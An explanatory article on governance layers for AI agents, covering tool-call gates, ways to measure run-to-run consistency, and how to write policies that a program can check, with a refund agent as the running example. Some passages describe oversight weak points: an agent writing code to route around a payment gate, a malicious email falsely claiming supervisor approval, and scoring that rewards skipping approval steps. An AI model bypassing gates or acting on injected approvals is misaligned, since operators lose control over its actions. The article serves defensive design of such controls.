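# Governance layers that make AI agents behave consistently, and what they cost in capability

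## What a governance layer does and what it can make the same

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out with a tool (a database query, an email, a payment), and the result goes back to the model, until the task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and keep records. An agent may act differently each time it receives the same task, so its behaviour is hard to test beforehand or reconstruct afterwards. A governance layer is software around the agent that restricts, corrects or predetermines its behaviour from outside the model. Its builders want the agent to behave more similarly from one run (a complete attempt at a task) to the next, which is called convergence, and still get its work done.

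A shop might run a customer-service agent that is allowed to refund up to $100 on its own but needs a person's approval for anything larger. Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software vendor meshIQ, describes a nearly identical rule in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*. In older business software, he observes, engineers build such a condition into the workflow, but a rule that exists only in an agent's prompt is just an instruction.

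### The agent loop

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent as a machine that moves from state to state, and they too use a support agent as their example. At the start of a round the state holds the customer's goal, the conversation so far, any policy text or account history the program has retrieved, the list of tools, and the condition of the outside world, such as the order database and the clock. The program turns part of this state into text and passes it to the model. The model produces an output token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The program parses that output into an action, for instance a call to the order-lookup tool with an order number. The tool returns an observation, the program adds it to the state, and the next round begins:

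S(r) → Y(r) → A(r) → O(r) → S(r+1)

Here r is the round, S the state, Y the model's output, A the action and O the observation. A run's path is its sequence of actions and results.

A model's output is only a proposal for action until the program executes it. When the model outputs a refund call, for example, no money moves until the program runs that call. The short interval between proposal and execution makes outside control possible.

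Runs of the same task can diverge because the program usually draws each token at random from probabilities that the model computes. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, the next token determines whether the agent looks up the order (63.7% probability), escalates the case (20.2%), asks the customer to clarify (14.2%) or denies the request (1.9%). Roughly one run in three therefore starts with something other than a lookup. A different action returns a different observation, so every later round starts from a different state. Changed data and the provider's servers also cause variation, even when the program always picks the most likely token. Over 8,000 runs on identical inputs, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) recorded between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per task on average, depending on the model.

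### Where a layer can act

A governance layer can act on the model's input. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes a component that runs before every model call. It fetches the rules for the current agent and workflow from a server, states them and the reasons for them in ordinary language, and puts this text at the start of the model's instructions. A layer can also filter the model's output, for example to catch a social security number in a draft email.

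To act on the tool call, a layer puts a gate between the proposal and its execution. The gate can allow the proposed action, block it, replace it or escalate it to a person. In *Agentao* (2026), a software harness for running agents, the gate is a function that takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the active policy (the set of rules in force), and returns "allow", "ask a person" or "deny". Lastly, a layer can fix the order of steps. The shop's engineers might write a program that always looks up the order, then checks eligibility, and calls the model only to word the reply.

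These positions differ in what they can guarantee. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that a prompt shifts the probabilities over an agent's possible paths without removing any path. Suppose a firmly worded instruction cuts the chance of an unapproved large refund from one case in fifty to one in five thousand. A shop with enough customers will still pay some of these refunds. The same objection applies to training, which changes the model that computes the probabilities but adds no check between an unlikely proposal and its execution. A gate blocks the refund call itself and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

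*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested the difference on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Its booking tools execute any well-formed call, and the airline's rules are in a document the model is told to follow. With gpt-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, 78% of the failures were silent: the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The researchers then added four gates, short functions that each read the proposed call and the current database, then either allow the call or return a reason for refusing it. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the gates solved it in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. More emphasis in the prompt would probably not have helped, because the model already had the rule but was using the wrong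 facts, while the gate took the facts from the database.

With a stronger model, gpt-5.2, the gates still fired in 43 of 250 runs. Some of those refusals may have been mistakes, since an audit of pooled runs showed that one of the four gates was wrong far more often than right, though the gate on cancellations was right all 161 times it fired. Reddy and colleagues found that the benchmark's ordinary instructions left violations for a gate to catch, but they did not test whether a sterner statement of the same rules would have worked as well as the gates.

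Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the checking software itself and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, in which no action can reach a tool without passing the check. Only enforced compliance gives a guarantee. Even then, an agent that can write and run code might build itself another route to the payment system, a problem they leave open. The guarantee also doesn't cover the quality of human decisions. A gate at the refund desk can ensure that a person approved the $140 but not that the person read the case, so Kaptein and colleagues treat approval as one more fallible step in the path.

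### Three aims under one word

Consistent behavior can mean that an agent produces identical output, makes the same decision on the same case, or stays within the same limits. A governance layer that achieves one of these may do little to achieve the others.

Identical output means the same words and the same tool calls, character for character. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 19 office tasks ten times on each of six models, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. The final text matched exactly in under 5% of comparisons, even when the agent used the same tools in the same order. Most of this variation was harmless. Differences in arguments had no detectable connection with whether the agent got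 the task right, and were typically as minor as "Alice" versus "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. This finding may not apply to arguments such as the amount in a refund call, where a different value would change the result.

Making the same decision on the same case is closer to what a customer would call fair treatment. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, compared decisions and paths in 2,957 recorded runs of synthetic financial tasks. On a set of 50 data problems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three trials on 84% of cases, but called its tools in the same order on only 26%. In a case involving a negative trade price, it recorded "quarantine" three times, but only one run called the tool that alerts a person. These labels need some caution, because the test program filled in "quarantine" whenever it could not read a decision. The open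 model GPT-OSS 20B did the reverse in three compliance cases, calling its tools in the same order but changing its decision. Consistency also doesn't prove that a decision is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* counted 61 pairings of a model with a hard task in which the agent acted consistently, and graders marked 52 of them wrong.

A gate can make an agent stay within the same limits. For example, suppose a customer paid $140 for a coffee grinder that arrived with a cracked lid, and asks the shop to put things right. The same agent might handle the message in any of these three ways.

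| Run | What the agent does | What the gate does | How the case ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up the order and proposes a refund of $140 | Holds the call until a supervisor approves it | The customer gets $140 back |
| B | Looks up the order, offers $60 if the customer keeps the grinder, and proposes that refund once the customer accepts | Allows it | The customer gets $60 and keeps the grinder |
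| C | Looks up the order and offers a replacement, which the customer accepts | Allows it, as the agent proposes no refund | The customer gets a new grinder and no money |

The gate enforced the $100 rule in all three runs, but the customer's result still depended on chance. Basu, whose company has an interest in governance software, concedes that a layer "creates predictable boundaries around nondeterministic execution" but does not make the agent deterministic.

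Better engineering of the gate would not close this gap, because limits and sameness are logically different kinds of requirement. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set T of all the runs it can produce. A limit is a set P of permitted runs, and the system obeys it when every run in T is also in P (T ⊆ P). Runs A, B and C are all in P, so an agent that produces all three obeys the limit. Sameness depends on how runs compare with each other. Observational determinism, one of the paper's examples, requires that any two runs in T that begin alike to an observer continue to look alike. Run B violates this only because the agent can also produce run A. The paper calls a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty.

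A gate that judges each run by itself therefore cannot check for sameness. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that a monitor must store the runs it has already observed and compare each new one with them. At the refund desk, the monitor would need a log of past cases and a test for whether two cases are the same. The test is harder to supply, because two customers with cracked grinders will rarely write the same message.

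Limits make decisions consistent when they permit only one outcome. If the shop added a rule that it refunds every damaged item in full, Runs B and C would be violations and the decision would converge on a refund, though the wording of the reply would still vary. Customers who would have preferred a replacement would get a refund instead. An agent can also be consistent while breaking the rules, for example by paying out $140 without asking anyone, every time and in the same words.

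### What counts as useful capability

A governance layer that blocks every action also prevents every prohibited one. In Kaptein and colleagues' formal model, an engine that blocks all tasks reduces both expected violations and the value of the work to zero. A measure for judging governance layers should therefore give no credit when an agent avoids violations by doing nothing or completes tasks by forbidden means.

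Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, supply one. Their benchmark has 375 tasks in web applications, with 3,057 attached rules, such as asking the user before deleting a record. For each task t they record C(t), which is 1 if the agent finished and 0 if it did not, and they count the violations. The score is

CuP(t) = C(t) × 1[violations in t = 0]

where the bracketed term is 1 if the agent broke no rule and 0 otherwise. The average over all tasks is "completion under policy". *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark built on enterprise software, uses the same product. Compliant task completion is a plain name for this quantity, and an agent's useful capability is its compliant task completion over the tasks that the operator wants done.

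On this definition, an agent loses no useful capability when it loses the ability to break the rules. An agent without a gate can close the grinder case in seconds by sending $140 to the customer. A raw completion score would count that as a success, even though the shop had decided against making refunds of that size that way. The three agents that Levy and colleagues tested, which are old by now, finished 24.3% of tasks and finished 15.0% without a violation. A gate that stopped all the violating runs and changed nothing else would reduce raw completion by more than a third and leave useful capability unchanged. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) also warns that scoring by raw completion encourages agents to avoid approval steps and disregard consent checks.

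Adding a gate can increase useful capability. In the airline experiment, the share of tasks that gpt-4o-mini completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share for gpt-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated. Without the gate, forbidden changes to bookings had been spoiling the final result, whereas a refusal gave the agent a chance to find a permitted way. The agent did not always take that chance, and on one task gpt-4o-mini kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

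Compliance alone is a poor guide to what a governance layer does. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-records software, 91.2% of 2,640 trials on tasks with a prohibition passed every check for forbidden actions. Most failures on those tasks occurred because the agent had not done the required work properly. Compliance scores also depend on how a benchmark treats attempts. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) counts a violation only if the forbidden change took effect, and logs requests that the policy refused without counting them. This is the right convention for judging a layer, because otherwise the violations that a gate prevented would count against it.

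The definition's weakness is that it takes the operator's rules as given. If a $100 limit is too low, and supervisors approve every $105 refund after a day's delay, compliant completion may look excellent even though customers are waiting unnecessarily. The capability cost should include that delay and the supervisors' hours, as well as any tasks the agent no longer finishes. The list of wanted tasks can also hide losses if the operator writes it after installing the layer, because it can leave out tasks the layer made impossible.

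## Measuring how much an agent's runs differ

Before adding a governance layer, an operator needs to know how much the agent's runs differ without one. The usual method is to give the agent the same tasks several times under the same conditions and compare the results. The measurement depends on which differences the operator counts, and an agent that fails every time can score well on some measures.

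### Collecting a baseline

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University ran agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task from two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The other benchmark, τ-bench, is the predecessor of τ²-bench and simulates airline customers who want refunds or changed bookings.

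The first step is to choose tasks whose answer keys someone has checked. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Nearly every agent was more accurate on those 26 tasks than on the full set, but consistency did not reliably improve.

The tasks should also be as vague as the requests the agent will get in use. In Yagubyan's experiment with office tasks, some requests were deliberately open, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The similarity of tool arguments between runs averaged 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on open ones. The similarity of tool order also fell, from 0.89 on clearly specified tasks to 0.79 on open ones. A baseline made only of clearly specified tasks would therefore understate how much the agent varies in use.

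The operator then repeats each task K times. Rabanser and colleagues set K at 5 and Yagubyan at 10, but even ten runs gave only moderately stable scores for a single model and task. When Yagubyan split the runs in half and scored each half separately, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.66. Yagubyan recommends that future work use at least 30 runs.

Each time the agent repeats a task, it must use the same model version and the same tools, and the database must be reset to the same starting state. The runs can still vary in other ways. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, so the agent may face a slightly different conversation each time. A model that grades the runs can also give the same run different grades. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, isolated this effect by grading the same recorded runs three times. For GPT-5.4, the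 success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points across regradings, compared with 1.21 points across complete reruns under somewhat different agent settings. Where possible, a fixed check is better than a model as grader. τ-bench uses one that compares the final database with the correct one.

Another choice is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into picking each token. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the provider allowed, which leaves mainly the variation from the provider's hardware and servers. They concede that this may overstate the consistency of agents that need a higher temperature to do their best work. Yagubyan used 1.0, the default for most providers, to measure agents as companies deploy them. Operators who want to predict how their own agents will behave should test with the settings they will use.

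Once the operator knows how much identical runs differ, it can change the conditions slightly. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In a second test, they changed the format of the tools, for example by renaming "reservation_id" to "reservationId" or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. In a third, they gave each call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout. The score for each test is the agent's accuracy with the change divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1.

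Most models handled faults and new formats almost as well as the original tasks. Rewording hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to a different web search. But the score compares only totals. An agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks in their original wording and a different set of 60 after rewording gets a perfect score of 1. An operator who wants to treat two customers alike however they phrase a request has to compare results task by task.

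### Scoring outcomes

Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency from the share of runs that succeed on each task. If p(t) is that share for task t, and there are T tasks, then

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p(t) − 1)²

The formula subtracts a rescaled variance from 1. If a fraction p of a task's runs succeed, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when half succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if they split evenly. An early preprint of the study misstated the calculation, so older citations may not match the final version.

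Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund and the agent approves it in three runs out of five. Then p = 0.6, and the task's score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The score is close to zero because the result is nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss.

τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024 as the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, pass^k is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of correctly serving eight customers who make the same request. To estimate pass^k from recorded runs, the operator calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, five runs with three successes form ten pairs, three of which contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.30. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same five runs, pass@2 is 0.90. Pass@k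 is relevant when a person can choose the better of two drafts, but not when the first run takes an action such as sending money.

| Successes in five runs | Success rate | Outcome consistency | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The 43% figure applies when every task has the same 90% chance of success. An agent could also reach 90% by always solving the same nine tasks in ten and always failing the tenth. Its pass^8 would be 90%, and its outcome consistency would be 1 instead of 0.64. This agent is much easier to govern, because the operator can identify the kind of task it fails and send those tasks to a person.

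An agent's average success rate can stay nearly the same across runs even when its results on individual tasks change. If an agent tossed a coin on each of 1,000 tasks, its success rate would usually be within two points of 50% in each run, although no single result would be predictable. The small standard deviations that *MM-ToolSandBox* reports therefore support its ranking of models, but they do not show that the same tasks succeed each time.

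Outcome consistency also comes out too high when K is small, because a few runs can agree by luck. The average excess is 4p(1 − p)/K. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true score of 0, but would average 0.2 over five runs and 0.5 over two. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

Scoring each run only as a success or failure may be too coarse. If an agent denies a valid refund in one run and sends it to the wrong account in another, the formula treats the two runs as identical because both failed. An alternative is to record each run's result and count how many runs match the most common one. *ARIA* (2026), a system that tests car infotainment software, did this for six test scenarios, running each five times on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 30 runs, 25 matched the most common result for their scenario and 24 matched the correct one.

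### Scoring paths

Runs that end the same way may get there by different routes. This matters to an auditor who has to explain a decision, and to anyone writing rules, because each new route may contain an action the rules don't cover. Rabanser and colleagues measure this variation in routes in two ways, both of which compare every pair of runs of a task and average the results.

Their first measure compares how often each type of action occurs. Let P and Q be the shares of each action type in two runs, and M the average of P and Q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the runs is

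JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over the action types. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the runs have no action type in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence, so that higher means more consistent.

Their second measure compares the order of actions. The edit distance between two runs is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Yagubyan used the same calculation for the order of tools.

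Suppose the refund agent reads the order, then the refund policy, and then proposes a refund. In a second run it reads the policy first, and in a third it never reads the policy.

| Compared with "order, policy, refund" | Action types | Action order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "policy, order, refund" | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| "order, refund" | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Rabanser and colleagues use the average of the two measures as their path score. On this score, the run that skipped the policy is closer to the original than the run that only changed the reading order, even though skipping the policy is far more likely to produce a wrong refund. Because the measures give every step the same weight, they can show an operator which tasks have unstable paths but not which differences are dangerous.

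Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, compare the meaning of actions. They start two independent runs from an identical history and ask a language model to judge each pair of actions. The disagreement d is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The divergence from a starting history s is the expected total

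U(s) = E[d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …]

where d₀ is the disagreement at the first step and γ is a discount, 0.8 in their experiments, that gives later steps less weight. Only the starting history is identical. After the runs part, the method pairs third action with third action, whatever has happened before. An agent that books the hotel and then the flight in one run, and the reverse in the other, gets two contradictions and then agreement at the confirmation, for a total of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, even though both trips are booked.

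A small neural network can learn to predict U from the text of the history, so it can give a warning at each turn, before the run has finished and without repeating the run. A low score also comes with a guarantee. If U is 0.1, two independent next actions contradict each other at most 10% of the time, and at least 80% of the agent's choices fall into one class of equivalent actions. The guarantee of a dominant class assumes that the judge is right and requires U below 0.25, but the lowest score that Abichandani and colleagues measured directly on their agents was 0.317.

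Their judge, GPT-4.1, labeled 94% of pairs contradictory when the agent had used the same tool with different arguments. That may be too strict for tasks like Yagubyan's office tasks, where most differences were harmless, but it would be about right if the argument that differed was the amount of a refund.

### What repeated runs have found

Models have improved much more in accuracy than in reliability. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success into one reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from May. One explanation they offer is that τ-bench gives an agent a fixed set of tools and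 fewer ways to go wrong, while GAIA requires it to use the open web. If so, narrowing an agent's choices should make it more consistent, but the study did not test this by changing the tools available for the same tasks.

The results for GPT-5.5 fit the pattern. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. An agent would get about that consistency if it had mixed results on five to seven of the 26 tasks and always passed or always failed each of the others. GPT-5.5 was the second most reliable of the 15 agents on that benchmark. Its combined consistency, which also covers paths and resource use, was 0.84 there but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

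Across the models, agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. GPT-5.5's path scores on τ-bench were 0.883 for action types and 0.815 for order. Resource use also varied, particularly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which makes budgeting difficult even if both answers are right.

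Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Yagubyan's results fit this pattern, although the six models tested are old by now. Tool-order similarity was 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.91 for GPT-4.1, and 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.87 for GPT-4o, with overlapping margins of error. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. A company that needs predictable routine work might therefore lose no consistency by using a cheaper model, as long as the model completes the tasks.

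Longer tasks seem to give runs more chances to diverge. In *ARIA*, scenarios that needed one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, while one involving a Wi-Fi setting deep in the menus produced all three possible results in five runs. Six scenarios are too few to confirm this. Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, and proposes comparing just those steps with a reference run. But even the hard tasks in that experiment took only three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps where runs could first differ.

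In Yagubyan's data, agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly for combinations of model and task with high similarity in tool order across runs, and 61.2% for those with low similarity. This gap overstates how well tool order predicts success, because the grading required agents to call certain tools. A run that left out a required tool both differed from the others and failed.

There is little comparable evidence on newer models. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to reconstruct electronic circuits by experimenting with their pins, ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 twice on each of 18 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on 27.8% of tasks, and on 38.9% when given guidance about the circuit's function, a difference of only two tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on 33.3% with or without the guidance. A model can fail to pass twice because the circuit is too hard for it or because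 its runs differ, so these figures cannot show whether the newer models are more consistent than the ones from spring 2026.

### Why consistent failure scores well

An agent that gets a task wrong in every run has p = 0, and (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, so it receives the same outcome consistency as an agent that is always right. Rabanser and colleagues intended this because they wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy. They point out that an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random.

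The score can mislead when read alone. An agent whose success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50% has become more useful, but its outcome consistency drops from 0.64 to 0. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on the hardest questions, probably because they reliably failed them. The same effect may partly explain why small models scored well on consistency. In *ChiProgramBench*, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max differed little between their two runs only because both runs scored near zero. Similarly, a gate that refused every refund would make a refund agent perfectly consistent.

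Training an agent for consistency carries the same risk. Abichandani and colleagues used their divergence measure as a reward when training small Qwen models, and progress on tasks became less variable in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench. On one task in that benchmark, the model's average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125, and the spread between runs narrowed because it failed more often. They caught this because they divided the spread by the average, which makes steady failure look worse.

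Reporting the success rate next to outcome consistency avoids most of the confusion. For a single figure, pass^k is better because repeated failure doesn't raise it. To judge a governance layer, the operator should count only compliant completions as successes. Then pass^k is the chance that k customers in a row get a correct result by permitted means.

### From a score to a requirement

Rabanser and colleagues propose that companies require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use. The minimums should depend on how much the agent does alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable if nobody checked.

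Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle." Providers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. The article also calls for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which is similar to what the tests with faults and changed formats measure.

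On a plain reading, the article requires steady performance over time, not identical outputs or paths. It doesn't specify a number of runs or a minimum score. A provider could check for this by repeating its baseline measurement after every change to the model, the prompt or the tools. But overall accuracy can hold steady while individual decisions vary, so an agent that screens applicants could pass the check and still accept a candidate in one run and reject them in the next.

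## Writing rules that can be enforced

A gate can make an agent's runs more consistent only if someone writes its limits in a form a program can check. A program can't test "Treat customers fairly", but it can test "Refuse a refund above $100 unless a supervisor has approved it", because it can look up the tool, the amount and the approval. Rewriting a policy as checks like this exposes its gaps, and some of its sentences can't be rewritten this way.

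### Policies too vague to check

Even researchers who test agents for safety rarely write checkable rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents with tools. Of these, 61% give the agent no security or safety policy and another 24% state only goals, so 85% lack a requirement that anyone could verify from a record of the agent's actions. Only 9% have one, and the researchers could not classify the remaining 6%.

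One benchmark includes the rule "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" but never defines "unsafe". Missing definitions can also lead to contradictory tests. In one task from CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for agents that work with customer records, the agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a sales lead is qualified. In another, it should answer an almost identical question, so no single rule fits both tasks.

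All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the whole agent cover narrow jobs, and four are about customer service. An airline agent has a short, fixed list of tools, so someone can write down what each tool must not do. This is far harder for an agent with a web browser and a command line. Hong and colleagues caution, however, that benchmarks may reflect researchers' interests more than companies' needs.

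### The parts of a checkable rule

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a program that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. Each rule contains the tools it applies to, a condition, a type, and the policy sentence it came from. For example, the airline policy in τ²-bench has the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The resulting rule applies to the tool that changes a reservation's flights. Its condition is that the cabin is basic economy, and its type is "forbidden", so the gate blocks the call when the condition is true.

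The other type, "precondition", blocks a call until its condition is true. The two types give different results when information is missing. Suppose a shop forbids a refund if the order record shows an earlier one. If the record fails to load, the gate detects no earlier refund and allows the call. If the shop instead uses a precondition requiring the record to show no earlier refund, the same failure blocks the call. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorization.

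Whether a rule works also depends on where its facts come from. In *NOMOS*, the gate accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. Otherwise, a malicious email could persuade the agent that a supervisor had approved a refund, and the agent would pass the false claim to the gate. A customer's confirmation covers only one attempt, so the agent has to ask again before retrying a failed change.

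Rewriting a policy this way forces its owner to settle ambiguities. The airline policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a change. If an agent lists three changes and the customer answers "yes", the policy doesn't make clear whether that covers all three or only the next one. Yu and colleagues applied both readings to the same recorded runs of an agent without a gate, and found that 66.3% of its changes broke a rule if each change needed its own confirmation, compared with 36.8% if one confirmation covered the whole list.

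### Four types of rule

Rules differ in what the gate must know to apply them. The refund desk could use any of these.

| What the rule is about | The shop's rule | What the gate needs |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments of one call | Refuse any refund above $100 | The amount in the proposed call |
| An earlier step | Refuse a refund above $100 unless a supervisor has approved that amount for that order | The amount, the order number and a log of approvals |
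| A running total | Refuse a refund that would bring a customer's total for the day above $100 | The amount and the customer's total so far |
| Meaning | Refuse a refund unless the customer has described damage to the item | A judgment about the customer's message |

Argument rules are the simplest, and a gate can make them more useful by comparing the arguments with a database. For instance, an airline's gate can check that the customer who asks to cancel a ticket owns it. But an argument rule doesn't account for earlier events, so the shop's version would block a $140 refund even after a supervisor had approved it.

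The rule about an earlier step fixes this, but it has to tie the approval to the order and the amount. Otherwise, approval to refund a $140 coffee grinder would also allow a $900 refund for something else.

Neither rule prevents an agent from splitting $140 into two refunds of $70. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a similar case, an assistant that must not transfer more than a fixed sum to any recipient in a day. The gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient and day. If s is the amount already sent, v the proposed amount and c the cap, the gate allows the transfer when

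s + v ≤ c

With a cap of $100, the first $70 passes because 0 + 70 ≤ 100, and the second fails because 70 + 70 > 100. The date has to come from a trusted clock, since an agent that supplied its own date could start a new counter at any time.

Rules about meaning are harder to enforce because a program can't look up the answer. "The lid is cracked" and "it came in two pieces" both describe damage but have no important word in common. The gate usually has to use a second model to judge the message, and that model will sometimes be wrong. The shop could instead have customers tick a box marked "damaged" on a form. A program can check the box reliably, but the rule would then guarantee only that the customer ticked it.

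### Why checks on single steps fall short

Kaptein and colleagues express all these rules as policies on paths. Each rule j is a function

π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose, P is its path so far, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all of the organization's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule, and for most rules it is simply 0 or 1. The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor who feeds in the same four inputs gets the same result.

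The main example is an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. An agent that prepares reports may need to do both. Each action is harmless by itself, but together they may leak customer data. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it must either allow both actions in any order or block one. A filter on the email's text would probably miss a paragraph that summarizes a confidential deal.

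A rule that takes the path into account can treat the email differently after the read. In Kaptein and colleagues' version, every data source has a sensitivity level, and the gate stores the highest level the agent has read. For an outside email, the rule returns that level divided by the maximum. On a scale up to 5, an email sent after the agent has read a level-4 record gets 0.8, while the same email sent before the read gets 0. For most rules, the gate can store a few values, such as the highest sensitivity level, the number of steps and whether a person has approved the action, instead of the whole path.

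Some violations involve more than one agent. A bank may separate its advisers from its traders so that traders cannot profit from confidential deals. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, each agent's path might contain no forbidden step. Only a gate with access to the shared record Σ can detect the violation.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of all rules into one score:

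v = 1 − Π (1 − π_j)

This is the probability that the action breaks at least one rule, if violations of different rules are independent. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, so the gate might block an action that no single rule would block. Independence is doubtful because several rules may react to the same database read. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. The software from Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work, treats the scores as severity ratings rather than measured probabilities. For now, rules that return only 0 or 1 are easier to justify.

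Path rules can also block too much. Once the reporting agent has read a confidential record, a simple path rule would stop it from emailing an outsider even about opening hours. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, try to be more precise by recording which earlier events could have influenced each action. They write rules in Datalog, a logic language designed for querying databases. One of them is

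Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

It means that the gate blocks action a if the action sends something outside, depends on untrusted input and depends on sensitive data. Further rules pass these labels along, so that any event that depends on a tainted event also becomes tainted. In the same notation, the refund rule would be

Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Above100(a), not Approved(a)

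The reporting agent can now email outsiders after reading a confidential record, as long as it has read nothing untrusted. If it has read both, the system blocks even the email about opening hours, because it assumes a model's output depends on every message the model received. The extra precision therefore helps most when several agents work in separate conversations.

### How much of a policy a program can check

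Hong and colleagues also sorted the written requirements for three benchmarks by whether ordinary program code could enforce them. They left out sentences that only gave information or concerned things the agent could not affect.

| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by program |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline customer service) | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench (voice assistant in a car) | 18 | 17 (94%) |
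| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

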